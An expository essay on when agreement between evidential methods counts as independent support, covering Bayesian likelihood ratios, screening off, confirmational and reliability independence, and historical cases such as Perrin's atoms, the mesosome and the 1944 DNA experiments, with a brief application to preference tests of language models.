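# What makes two evidential methods independent: the philosophical accounts and their application to behavioral tests of AI agents

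## Why agreement between methods needs independence

People often check a claim by more than one method and treat agreement among the methods as stronger evidence than any single result. Philosophers of science study this practice under several names, including robustness, triangulation and convergence. Most of them hold that the methods must be independent of one another. They disagree about what independence means, and two methods can count as independent under one definition but not another.

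A method here is any procedure whose result bears on a hypothesis, such as a laboratory measurement, a witness's report or a questionnaire. H stands for the target hypothesis, the claim that researchers hope the results will support.

### The argument from agreement

*Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (Hudson 2026) sets out the basic form of the argument. Several procedures each lead to claim A, so A is probably true. Each procedure is fallible, but the truth of A would explain why they agree. If A is false, they have all erred in the same direction, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

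The standard example comes from the French physicist Jean Perrin, who argued early in the twentieth century that atoms exist. His evidence was that measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed chemical quantity of a substance, came out much the same whether physicists worked from gases, the jostling of particles in a fluid or the blue of the sky. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, counts thirteen distinct ways of measuring it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, quoted in Stegenga and Menon's *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017), thought such agreement would be a miracle if matter did not consist of molecules and atoms. According to *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers’ Stories*, Perrin used the agreement to defend both the measured values and the auxiliary assumptions behind the measurements.

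Salmon also gave a more everyday example, to which Hudson adds numbers. Ten witnesses at a crime scene report the same license plate for a suspect's cab, a random string of six letters and digits. There are 36⁶ such plates, or about 2.2 billion, so even two people guessing would almost never name the same one. Salmon concluded that the agreement should greatly raise confidence in the report, even if no witness was particularly reliable.

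The philosopher William Wimsatt expressed the idea as a short calculation, which Schupbach reports. If each of n methods fails with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that they all fail is pⁿ. With p = 0.2, two methods both fail with probability 0.04, and three all fail with probability 0.008.

### When the methods share a fault

The multiplication in Wimsatt's calculation is valid only if one method's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing. Hudson shows how easily this condition can be violated. If the cab has a trick license plate whose characters the driver can change at will, ten witnesses with good eyes and a clear view can all report the same wrong number. Their agreement is not improbable, and an eleventh witness would not help. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, make the general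 point that if all the methods are wrong, they may agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. Stegenga and Menon recount how the biologist Fitz-James observed it with electron and light microscopes, used several techniques to preserve the cells, and claimed to see it in living bacteria with a special stain. Other researchers purified mesosomes and tried well into the 1970s to work out what they did. Most scientists now think mesosomes were an artifact. The varied observations had relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples, so their agreement was evidence about the technique. A doubtful step that several methods all depend on is a bottleneck.

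H can be true even when the methods that support it share a bottleneck. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of pneumococcus bacterium into another. Critics replied that all six came from analyses of the same purified extract, which could have contained a little protein, since the chemical tests of the day could miss up to 5 percent. The hypothesis was right, but the critics' complaint about the evidence was fair. Because all six analyses relied on the same extract, their agreement did not show that six separate errors would have been needed to produce a wrong conclusion.

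Because of such problems, Hudson rejects the idea that agreement has any special value. Most writers have instead tried to say when an inference from agreement is justified, and some arithmetic helps with that.

### Putting numbers on agreement

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B holds. It can differ greatly from P(B | A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with the Americans who were alive at the start of 2000. About 8 percent of those aged 75 or more died during the year, which is P(death | old). About 57 percent of those who died during the year were 75 or more, which is P(old | death).

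Someone weighing evidence usually has a grip on one order and wants the other. A researcher may know how often a method comes back positive when H is true, but wants to know how probable H is when the method has come back positive. The probability of H before the result is the *prior*, and the probability of H after it is the *posterior*. Bayes' theorem connects them, and it takes its simplest form in odds. The odds of H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a probability of 7/12. The rule is then:

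posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where

likelihood ratio = P(result | H) / P(result | not-H).

The likelihood ratio measures how much better H predicts the result than not-H does. A ratio above 1 supports H, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the probability of H unchanged.

A hypothesis H with a prior probability of 0.5 has prior odds of 1 to 1. If a method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 when H is true and 0.2 when H is false, one positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The posterior odds are then 4 to 1, and the posterior probability of H is 0.80.

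If a second method has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first method's, both methods come back positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when H is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when H is false. The likelihood ratio is then 16, and the posterior is 16/17, or about 0.94.

Suppose instead that the second method is an assistant who copies the first result. Both are positive whenever the first is, so the two probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is still 4, and the posterior stays at 0.80. Hudson gives a similar example, a procedure that consists only of recalling another procedure's result. An assistant who copies half the time, at random, and does honest work otherwise falls between these extremes.

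| Positive results | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Two independent methods | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.94 |
| One method and a copy of it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| One method and a second that copies it half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.86 |

In the last row, copying half the time lowers the likelihood ratio from 16 to 6, almost entirely because the chance of two positives when H is false triples from 0.04 to 0.12. A second positive supports H only because the second method could have returned a negative, and was more likely to do so if H was false. When the second method copies a positive from the first, it has no chance of returning a negative.

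Wimsatt's 0.04 appears in the table as the probability of two positives if H is false. The probability that H is false given two positives is instead 1/17, or about 0.06, and it also depends on the prior. If the prior were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the same two independent positives would raise the probability of H to only 0.14.

Even when two methods are independent in the relevant sense, their results are correlated, because both methods respond to H. Before any results are in, the second method has a probability of 0.5 of coming back positive. After a positive from the first, H has a probability of 0.80, and the second method's chance of a positive rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Problems arise when the results are also connected in some other way, and causal graphs are convenient for distinguishing the two kinds of connection.

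### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether H is true or a method's result. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y. A path is a chain of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and it can be open or blocked. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent, which means that learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. An open path normally makes them dependent, although in rare cases two open paths cancel out.

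Whether a path is open depends on the variables between its ends and on which of them we already know. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* lists four ways to connect three variables in a row, but only three distinct patterns, because two of the four are the same chain running in opposite directions.

| Pattern | If B is unknown | If B is known |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C | open | blocked |
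| Common cause: A ← B → C | open | blocked |
| Collider: A → B ← C | blocked | open |

Stegenga and Menon borrow a medical example of a common cause. Bacteria in the blood cause both internal bleeding and inflammation of the lymph system. A doctor who finds the bleeding should expect the inflammation too. But if the doctor already knows whether the bacteria are present, the bleeding tells them nothing more about the inflammation. In the usual jargon, the bacteria *screen off* one symptom from the other.

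A collider, which is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, behaves the opposite way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, which lights only if the gas is on and someone presses the igniter. Knowing whether the gas is on does not help you tell whether anyone pressed the igniter. But once you know that the grill has not lit, the two become connected, because if someone did press the igniter, the gas must be off. Knowing about a later effect of the collider, such as meat that is still raw after an hour on the grill, can also connect the two.

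Two methods give results R1 and R2. In the good case, the graph contains only R1 ← H → R2. H is a common cause of the results, and someone who knew whether H was true could learn nothing about one result from the other. A fault F that affects both methods, such as one in the preparation of the bacterial samples, adds a second path, R1 ← F → R2, which stays open even when H is known. The copying assistant corresponds to a direct arrow from R1 to R2, which no variable can block.

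The graph with F also contains a collider, R1, because H and F both have arrows into it. Before anyone has looked through a microscope, the quality of the sample preparation has no bearing on whether mesosomes exist. Once a biologist sees what looks like a mesosome, a real structure and a faulty preparation become competing explanations of the sighting, so evidence for the fault weakens the support for the structure. Doubts about a laboratory technique could therefore count against mesosomes, even though the technique has no influence on what bacteria contain.

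### Tests of a trained agent, and four answers

Researchers have begun to apply the argument from agreement to AI systems. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what language models said they preferred with what the models chose in a virtual environment. They reasoned that if several independent measures correlate across many conditions, the measures are most plausibly tracking the same thing. However, they tested only Anthropic's models in the virtual environment, and they had to assume that the models' choices did not simply reflect a tendency to please people, which could shape both what the models say and what they choose. The way models are asked may matter too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how it affects the gap between the preferences a model states and those its choices reveal. Even when a whole set of behavioral tests points to the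 same goal in one trained agent, the tests share that agent's training, and often much else, which raises the question of how much their agreement should count as evidence.

Philosophers have given four main accounts of independence. Probabilistic definitions treat it as a relation among probabilities, such as the hypothesis screening off one result from the other. Stegenga and Menon distinguish ontic independence, where the methods rest on different materials, assumptions or theories, from probabilistic independence, and they base their own condition on the probabilistic kind. Kuorikoski and Marchionni call methods independent when the causal processes that produce their data do not share systematic errors and biases. Schupbach focuses on explanation instead of independence, and holds that a further method adds the right sort of diversity when it can rule out a rival explanation that the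 earlier methods had not ruled out.

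## Probabilistic definitions of independence

Some philosophers have applied probability theory's definition of independence directly to evidence. That definition suits evidence poorly, and other philosophers have proposed at least three alternatives.

One example is enough to compare all four. Let R1 and R2 be positive results from two methods. As before, each method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false, and the prior probability of H is 0.5. In an *honest pair*, the methods' errors are unconnected. In a *copying pair*, one method repeats the other's result.

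### Unconditional independence

Two results are unconditionally independent if

P(R1 & R2) = P(R1) × P(R2).

The honest pair fails this test, since R1 raises the probability of R2 from 0.50 to 0.68.

More accurate methods depart further from unconditional independence. Schlosshauer and Wheeler give the rule that if H screens off the results from each other, the correlation between them is the product of each result's correlation with H. In the honest pair, each result has a correlation of 0.6 with H, so their correlation with each other is 0.36. The results of two perfect methods would have a correlation of 1.

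No two methods with these error rates can satisfy the definition at this prior, however their errors are related. When H is true, each method misses it one time in five, so both come back positive at least 60 percent of the time. P(R1 & R2) is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, but the definition requires it to be 0.25.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach nevertheless built an account of diverse evidence on this definition. As Wayne (1995), in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence*, reports, they call two pieces of evidence similar if one raises the probability of the other, and more similar the more it does so. Wayne turns this into a measure:

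S(R1, R2) = P(R1 & R2) / (P(R1) × P(R2)).

A value of 1 means the evidence is fully diverse, and higher values mean it is more similar. The honest pair scores 1.36 and the copying pair scores 2. In Wayne's example, measurements of gravity on two successive Mondays are similar, while a measurement of gravity and evidence of life on Mars are diverse. This may be a problem, since the evidence about Mars counts as diverse only because it has no bearing on gravity.

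The account does have a rationale. By Bayes' theorem,

P(H | R2) = P(H) × P(R2 | H) / P(R2).

The less we expected R2, the smaller the denominator and the more R2 raises the probability of H. If R1 has already led us to expect R2, then R2 raises that probability by less. This reasoning works best when H entails both results, because P(R2 | H) is then 1 whatever else we know. Otherwise, R1 can change the numerator too.

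One of Wayne's two objections is to John Earman's version, which measures diversity by how slowly the probability of each new result rises as earlier ones come in. Wayne points out that this mixes up how correlated the results are with how probable each was initially. In November 1974, teams at two particle accelerators independently discovered a new particle, the J/psi. The two results were highly correlated, but so unexpected that they supported the electroweak model of subatomic interactions far more than a wide range of unsurprising results did. So diverse evidence has an advantage only if the individual results are about equally probable beforehand.

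The other objection is that the account takes the correlations as given. It was reasonable to regard optical and electromagnetic phenomena as diverse before James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, but physicists now regard them as very similar. Wayne thinks that an account of diversity should explain how theory changes such judgments, and that this one does not.

Steel (1996), in *Bayesianism and the Value of Diverse Evidence*, replied that one of the approaches Wayne criticized does an excellent job of explaining when and why diversity is valuable. Myrvold (1996), in a reply to Wayne, agreed that Howson and Urbach's account was incomplete, but thought the missing piece was the hypothesis itself. Diversity matters only in relation to a hypothesis. Helgeson (2013), in *Diverse evidence, independent evidence, and Darwin's arguments from anatomy and biogeography*, sets out the resulting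 formula, which for two results is

P(H | R1 & R2) / P(H) = [P(H | R1) / P(H)] × [P(H | R2) / P(H)] × [S(R1, R2 | H) / S(R1, R2)].

The first two factors measure how much each result supports H by itself. The last is the *interaction term*, which compares how similar the results are assuming H is true with how similar they are without that assumption. In the running example, each result alone multiplies the probability of H by 1.6, so only the interaction term varies.

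| Two positives from | S given H | S | Interaction term | Posterior ÷ prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pair | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.74 | 1.88 |
| Method and half-time copier | 1.13 | 1.68 | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Copying pair | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 1.60 |

The interaction term ranks the pairs correctly. It is below 1 even for the honest pair, partly because a hypothesis that starts at 0.5 can at most double in probability, so comparing the terms across pairs is more informative than looking at any single value. However, as Helgeson reports, Schlosshauer and Wheeler show that a pair with a lower interaction term can still support H more if its individual results are stronger.

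All of the confirmation can come from the interaction term, as in Helgeson's example of four ways of collecting data on coin flips. One hypothesis is that the probability of heads is the same for all four, and three rivals let it vary to different extents. The frequency of heads from any one method doesn't favor any of these hypotheses. But when the four frequencies are close together, the probability of the first hypothesis rises by a factor of 2.67.

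### Screening off

Suppose that a newspaper and a radio station each sent a reporter to last night's ball game, and both report that the home team won. Either report makes the other more probable, so they are not unconditionally independent, but the outcome of the game screens them off from each other. Written as formulas, screening off takes two equations:

P(R1 & R2 | H) = P(R1 | H) × P(R2 | H)

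P(R1 & R2 | not-H) = P(R1 | not-H) × P(R2 | not-H).

Dividing one equation by the other gives

P(R1 & R2 | H) / P(R1 & R2 | not-H) = [P(R1 | H) / P(R1 | not-H)] × [P(R2 | H) / P(R2 | not-H)].

The likelihood ratio of the two results together is therefore the product of their separate ratios. This is why two positives from the honest pair had a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. If both ratios are above 1, their product is larger than either, so the two results together support H more than either does alone. Stegenga and Menon's own condition, conditional probabilistic independence (CPI), combines screening off with the requirement that each result support H.

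Stegenga and Menon write out only the equation for H. In their graph, H blocks the only path between the results whether H is true or false, so the equation for not-H also follows. Without that second equation, the multiplication can give a badly wrong result.

Suppose that a doctor runs two blood tests for a disease. If the patient has the disease, each test detects it with probability 0.8, and the tests miss it independently of each other. Among people without the disease, 20 percent carry a harmless virus that sets off both tests every time, and nothing else causes false positives. Nobody has both the virus and the disease. The results are independent given H, and each positive alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Two positives have a ratio of only

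0.64 / 0.20 = 3.2.

If the patient's initial probability of having the disease is 0.5, one positive test raises it to 0.80, and a second positive lowers it to 0.76. The second positive fits the virus slightly better than the disease, because the virus always sets off both tests, whereas the disease does so only 64 percent of the time.

The example also shows why independence given not-H is hard to achieve. If we divide the people without the disease into carriers and non-carriers, the test results are independent within each group, because every carrier tests positive twice and no non-carrier tests positive. In the combined group, the results are dependent, because anyone who tests positive once must be a carrier and will test positive again. Not-H usually covers several rival hypotheses, as it does here, and Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*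 bases part of its case against probabilistic definitions on that fact.

Hudson has the opposite worry, that conditional independence is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experiment supports a claim and is rerun a little later. If the claim is true, Hudson argues, the first result makes no difference to the probability that the rerun will support it too. A scientist could therefore push the claim's probability toward its upper limit by repeating the experiment with trivial changes, which is absurd.

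But Hudson's argument conditions only on the claim being true. If the claim is false and the apparatus has a lasting fault, one false positive is a good sign that the rerun will produce another, so the results are not independent given not-H. The repetitions may not be independent even when the claim is true, because an apparatus that misses a real effect on Monday may be more likely to miss it on Tuesday.

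Hudson does go on to blame common causes unrelated to the truth of the claim, which is close to the right diagnosis. One way to deal with these causes is to condition on them as well as on the truth. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four kinds of probabilistic independence among opinions and argue that which kind applies depends on the causal network in which people form them. Hudson reports that one of their conditions requires opinions to be independent given both the truth and the common causes. The blood tests meet this condition, since anyone who knows whether a patient has the disease and whether they carry the virus can learn nothing more about one test from the other. But for a doctor who does not know whether the patient carries the virus, the likelihood ratio is still 3.2.

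### Confirmational independence

Screening off is about whether one result predicts another. We could ask instead whether one result affects how much the other supports H. This is the idea behind confirmational independence, which Branden Fitelson proposed in 2001:

c(H, R1 | R2) = c(H, R1), and likewise with R1 and R2 swapped.

Here c(H, R1) is the degree to which R1 supports H, and c(H, R1 | R2) is the degree to which R1 supports H for someone who already knows R2. If each result supports H and the two are confirmationally independent, together they support H more than either does alone. According to Schupbach, this holds on all of the most popular measures of support. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has used the definition to explain why diversity among climate models matters.

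Whether two results satisfy it depends on how one measures support. On the usual Bayesian account, which Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004) state in a paper on irrelevant conjunctions, evidence confirms H just when it raises the probability of H. That settles whether there is support but not how much. Fitelson (1997), in *Wayne, Horwich, and Evidential Diversity*, compares three measures, which give these values for the honest pair:

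| Measure of support | R1 alone | R2, once R1 is known |
|---|---|---|
| Difference: P(H \| R) − P(H) | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Ratio: P(H \| R) / P(H) | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| Likelihood ratio: P(R \| H) / P(R \| not-H) | 4 | 4 |

If we measure support by the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, each result contributes 2 and the pair contributes 4, so independent support adds up. By the difference measure, R2 supports H less than half as much as R1 did. To count equally, R2 would have to raise the probability of H from 0.80 to 1.10 on the difference measure, or to 1.28 on the ratio measure. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so on either measure no two methods this accurate could be independent at this prior.

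The difference measure's result also depends on the prior, even when the methods and their errors stay the same. If the prior probability of H is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the first positive raises the probability by 0.03 and the second by 0.10, so the second seems to provide more than three times as much support.

In *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, Fitelson starts from requirements suggested by Charles Sanders Peirce, which many measures of confirmation satisfy. He then adds constraints that rule out all but a very small class of them. One of these constraints, as Schupbach explains, is that if H screens off two results from each other, they must count as confirmationally independent. Fitelson proposes this as a test that any good measure should pass, not as a theorem about every measure.

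The difference and ratio measures fail this test, as the table shows. The likelihood ratio passes because when H screens off the results, P(R1 | H & R2) equals P(R1 | H), and the same holds for not-H. Any measure that depends only on the likelihood ratio, such as its logarithm, passes for the same reason. Fitelson (1997) concluded that only a small class of likelihood-based measures could handle independent support.

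A defender of the difference measure could reject Fitelson's test, since the measure fits some intuitions about strength. Evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 seems much stronger than evidence that raises one from 0.0001 to 0.001, yet the ratio measure gives the second a slightly higher score, 10 to 9. But the likelihood ratio also fits this intuition, with a score of 81 for the larger rise and about 10 for the smaller one, so the intuition is no reason to give up the test.

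### Reliability independence

Wimsatt's definition is about mistakes. Two methods are reliability independent if

P(both methods fail) = P(method 1 fails) × P(method 2 fails),

which is the condition that Wimsatt's pⁿ depends on. Schupbach explains the appeal with a comparison between chains and webs. A chain of reasoning is at best as strong as its weakest link, whereas a web of independent lines of support is at least as strong as its strongest strand. The formula pⁿ gives the comparison a number.

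The formula uses the same p for every method for simplicity, but one could multiply different failure rates instead. The more important assumption is that the failures stay independent however many methods one adds. Suppose each method still fails 20 percent of the time, but 2 of those percentage points come from a single shared fault that makes every method fail at once, and the remaining failures are independent.

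| Number of methods | Chance that all fail, by pⁿ | Chance that all fail, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.020 |

With two methods, the shared fault makes only a modest difference. With ten, Wimsatt's formula puts the chance that all of them fail at about one in ten million, while the true chance is one in fifty. Adding methods cannot reduce the chance of joint failure below the chance of the shared fault.

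The formula also treats all failures alike. A method can miss something real or detect something that is not there, and only the second kind of failure can produce a positive result when H is false. If a method rarely misses but often gives false positives, its overall failure rate will be too low to use in judging whether H is false despite several positive results.

### How the definitions are related

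The following pairs of methods show how much the definitions differ. H has a prior of 0.5 in every pair, and confirmational independence uses the likelihood ratio as its measure of confirmation. Each cell gives the probability if H is true, followed by the probability if H is false.

| Pair | Each positive | Both positive | Unconditional | Screening off | Confirmational | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
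| A | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.64, 0.04 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.36, 0.14 | yes | no | no | no |
| C | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.72, 0.045 | no | no | yes | no |
| D | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.60, 0.08 | no | no | no | yes |
| E | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.81, 0.16 | no | yes | yes | no |

Pair A is the honest pair. It satisfies everything except unconditional independence, and this is no accident. If H screens off the results, then

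P(R1 & R2) − P(R1) × P(R2) = P(H) × P(not-H) × [P(R1 | H) − P(R1 | not-H)] × [P(R2 | H) − P(R2 | not-H)].

For pair A this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. It is positive whenever both results support H and H is still uncertain, so two such results that are screened off by H can't also be unconditionally independent.

The methods in pair B are unconditionally independent. They are less accurate, and their false positives coincide 14 percent of the time, less than the 16 percent expected by chance. Two positives therefore have a likelihood ratio of 2.57, against 2.25 if H had screened them off. Unconditional independence thus describes methods whose errors coincide less often than chance, which is better than having unconnected errors but is not what people mean by independent methods. Pair B would also be confirmationally independent by the ratio measure, since each positive result alone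 multiplies the probability of H by 1.2 and the two together multiply it by 1.44.

In pair C, two positives occur together 1.125 times as often as they would under screening off, both when H is true and when it is false. This factor cancels out of the likelihood ratio, so the ratio is 16, as it is for the honest pair. The factor cancels only for two positives, and two negatives from pair C are much weaker evidence against H than two negatives from the honest pair. Confirmational independence can therefore hold for some results and not others, whereas screening off, if it holds for two positives, holds for every combination of results.

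The methods in pair D never fail together when H is true, but they fail together 8 percent of the time when H is false. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of joint failure is 0.04, which matches Wimsatt's formula. But two positive results have a likelihood ratio of only 7.5. Pairs A and D have the same failure rates and the same chance of joint failure, but two positive results are more than twice as strong evidence for H when they come from A.

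In pair E, H does screen off the results, but each method gives a false positive 40 percent of the time when H is false and misses H only 10 percent of the time when it is true. If one method has failed, H is more likely to be false, which raises the other's chance of having failed from 0.25 to 0.34. If each method's failure rate were the same whether or not H was true, screening off would guarantee reliability independence, as it does in pair A.

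Screening off guarantees confirmational independence, but only if support is measured by the likelihood ratio or something equivalent. There are no other implications among the four definitions.

### The same evidence, divided differently

All four definitions assume that the evidence is already divided into separate pieces. *Does Evidential Variety Depend on How the Evidence Is Described?* argues that this is a problem for two Bayesian accounts that define variety by the probabilities of the pieces. On both accounts, whether one body of evidence is more varied than another depends on how we divide them, and any two bodies of evidence can be redescribed so that they are equally varied.

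The running example shows how this can happen. Instead of describing two positives as "method 1 came back positive" and "method 2 came back positive", we can describe them as "method 1 came back positive" and "the methods agreed". The total evidence is the same. For the honest pair, the probability of agreement is 0.68 whether H is true or false, and

P(R1 & agreement) = 0.34 = 0.50 × 0.68.

So the honest pair's new pieces of evidence are unconditionally independent, and their S is 1. The copying pair is certain to agree, so its S is also 1. Both pairs' evidence is therefore perfectly diverse on the new description, although the copying pair's was much less diverse than the honest pair's on the old one.

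Screening off does even worse, because it now passes the copying pair and fails the honest one. The copying pair passes because its methods are certain to agree, so method 1's result cannot change the probability of agreement. The honest pair fails because, if H is true, the probability that method 1 is positive and the two methods agree is 0.64, while the product of the separate probabilities is 0.8 × 0.68 ≈ 0.54.

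The description affects whether the evidence counts as independent, but not how strongly it supports H. After the redescription, the likelihood ratio of the total evidence is still 16 for the honest pair and 4 for the copying pair. Helgeson makes a similar comparison with the coin flips, calculating once from the frequencies of heads and once from the differences between them, and gets almost the same probabilities for the hypotheses.

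Someone who wants to keep the definitions therefore needs a reason to prefer one way of dividing the evidence. Helgeson proposes that two sets of data are different in kind if, according to at least one hypothesis under consideration, different processes produced them. His example is the air pressure readings that Périer took with a mercury tube at the top of a mountain, some in a sheltered spot and some in the open. The sheltered and exposed readings are different kinds of evidence if one rival hypothesis is that wind affects the readings, but they may be the same kind if nobody takes such a hypothesis seriously.

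A more obvious answer is to divide the evidence by the procedure that produced it. Two laboratory methods each produce a result, but researchers can establish that "the methods agreed" only by comparing those results. This rules out the awkward redescription, but it relies on how researchers physically obtained the evidence, which is information the probabilities alone do not contain.

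## Stegenga and Menon: different materials are not enough

When philosophers call two methods independent, they often mean that the methods differ physically. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence, meaning that the methods depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. They find the idea in several earlier writers, including Wesley Salmon, who asked readers to notice how many different substances and phenomena Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number involved.

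In *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, Culp (1995) replies to H. M. Collins, who claimed that experimenters can tell whether a technique is working only by checking whether it produces the data they expect. Culp argues that agreement between techniques is compelling if the techniques do not all rely on the same theoretical presuppositions to interpret their raw data.

Hacking's *Microscopes* discusses a similar doubt. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had concluded that we do not see through microscopes, since nobody can check what a blood platelet looks like with the naked eye. According to Hacking, scientists can check whether something seen under a microscope is real by looking again with a different kind of microscope. If the two instruments rely on what Hacking called "essentially unrelated chunks of physics", a feature that appears in both probably belongs to the specimen.

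A light microscope and an electron microscope are ontically independent whatever scientists use them to study. Stegenga and Menon's own condition, conditional probabilistic independence (CPI), refers to a particular hypothesis. Two results R1 and R2 satisfy it if

1. P(H | R1) > P(H)
2. P(H | R2) > P(H)
3. P(R1 & R2 | H) = P(R1 | H) × P(R2 | H)
4. P(R1 & R2 | not-H) = P(R1 | not-H) × P(R2 | not-H).

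Conditions 1 and 2 require each result to support H by itself, and conditions 3 and 4 are the two screening-off equations. Stegenga and Menon argue that many philosophers have wrongly treated ontic independence as enough to justify an argument from agreement. Only CPI guarantees that two supporting results support H more strongly than one does.

### The ideal case, and what the methods may share

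Stegenga and Menon draw a causal graph of the situation in which an argument from agreement works. With R1 and R2 for the results, it looks like this:

A1, A2 → R1 ← C1 ← H → C2 → R2 ← A3, A4

C1 and C2 are testable consequences of H. H must make them more probable but doesn't have to entail them. The results R1 and R2 indicate whether C1 and C2 are true, but only if certain auxiliary assumptions (the As in the graph) hold. Background theories support these assumptions.

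If a substance is DNA, for instance, it should contain about 1.69 times as much nitrogen as phosphorus by weight (C1). The ratio a chemist measures (R1) is a good guide to C1 only if the equipment is working and the sample is not contaminated.

As in the earlier, simpler graph, H blocks the only path between the two results, so conditions 3 and 4 hold. A doubtful assumption that affected both results would open another path.

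Stegenga and Menon suspect that any two real methods share some background theory. Two optical instruments both assume wave optics, for example, but nobody thinks that their agreement might be due to a mistake in wave optics. A common cause can only carry information between two results if we are unsure about its value. We can therefore leave an assumption out of the graph if its probability is practically 1.

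We can quantify this with the honest pair of methods from earlier, each of which comes back positive with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Suppose that H has a prior probability of 0.5 and that both methods rely on the same assumption, whose truth is independent of H. If the assumption is false, both methods always come back positive.

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Likelihood ratio of one positive | Likelihood ratio of two positives | Posterior after two positives |
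|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 13.0 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 0.75 |

A one-in-a-thousand doubt makes almost no difference here, and a one-in-ten doubt removes more than two thirds of the likelihood ratio. But the more accurate the methods are, the more certain the assumption has to be. If each method were right 99 percent of the time, two positives would have a likelihood ratio of 9,801 without any shared doubt, and only about 890 with a one-in-a-thousand doubt. Two methods this accurate would so rarely give unconnected false positives together that even an unlikely shared mistake would cause most of their joint false positives.

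### Six analyses of one substance

Stegenga and Menon use the word "pseudorobustness", which they credit to Wimsatt, for agreement that seems to justify this kind of argument but doesn't. Their two historical examples are the bottleneck cases described earlier: the bacterial mesosome and the 1944 work on DNA, which grew out of a surprising experiment on mice.

In 1928 the British medical researcher Fred Griffith injected mice with live pneumococci of a harmless strain and heat-killed pneumococci of a deadly type. Many of the mice died, and Griffith found live bacteria of the deadly type in their blood. Something in the dead cells had changed the live ones, and the change was hereditary. Oswald Avery, who studied pneumococci at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, at first refused to believe it, according to Rockefeller University's booklet *In Celebration of the 50th Anniversary* (1994).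 The booklet reprints the paper in which Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty later identified the substance responsible.

They grew the deadly type in batches of up to 75 liters, killed the cells with heat and made an extract from them. They shook the extract with chloroform to remove protein, used an enzyme to digest the sugary material of the bacterial capsule, and repeated the chloroform step. Then they added alcohol drop by drop until the active material separated out as fibers, which wound around the stirring rod. A 75-liter batch yielded 10 to 25 milligrams.

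Stegenga and Menon divide the evidence that this material was DNA into six kinds.

| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Chemical composition | The ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus averaged 1.67 across four preparations, against 1.69 in theory |
| Enzymes that break down protein or RNA | No effect on the material's power to transform bacteria |
| Enzymes that break down DNA | Destroyed that power |
| Absorption of ultraviolet light | Peaked at a wavelength characteristic of nucleic acids |
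| Movement in an electric field | One fast component, as expected of a nucleic acid, which carried the transforming power |
| Molecular weight | About 500,000, in line with DNA |

The strongest critic was Alfred Mirsky, a colleague at the Rockefeller Institute who had supplied some of the DNA samples on which the team tested its enzymes. *The Identity of the Transforming Substance*, a historical account of the case, quotes Mirsky and his coauthor Pollister, who wrote in 1946 that a preparation with as much as 5 percent protein would still give a negative result on the Millon test, one of the most sensitive direct tests for protein. They added that chemical composition could not rule out protein either, because 2 percent protein would change the nitrogen-phosphorus ratio by no more than it already varied among the purest preparations. Mirsky also pointed out that the team's protein-digesting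 enzymes do not break down every protein.

The 5 percent figure was the most protein that could have escaped the test, not an amount anyone had found. But much less might have been enough to transform bacteria. The material could do so in doses of three billionths of a gram, and Stegenga (2011) notes in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene* that even 99.99 percent pure DNA could have contained millions of protein molecules. In *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation*, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty (1944) reported no demonstrable protein "within the limits of the methods" and allowed that minute amounts of some other substance might be responsible.

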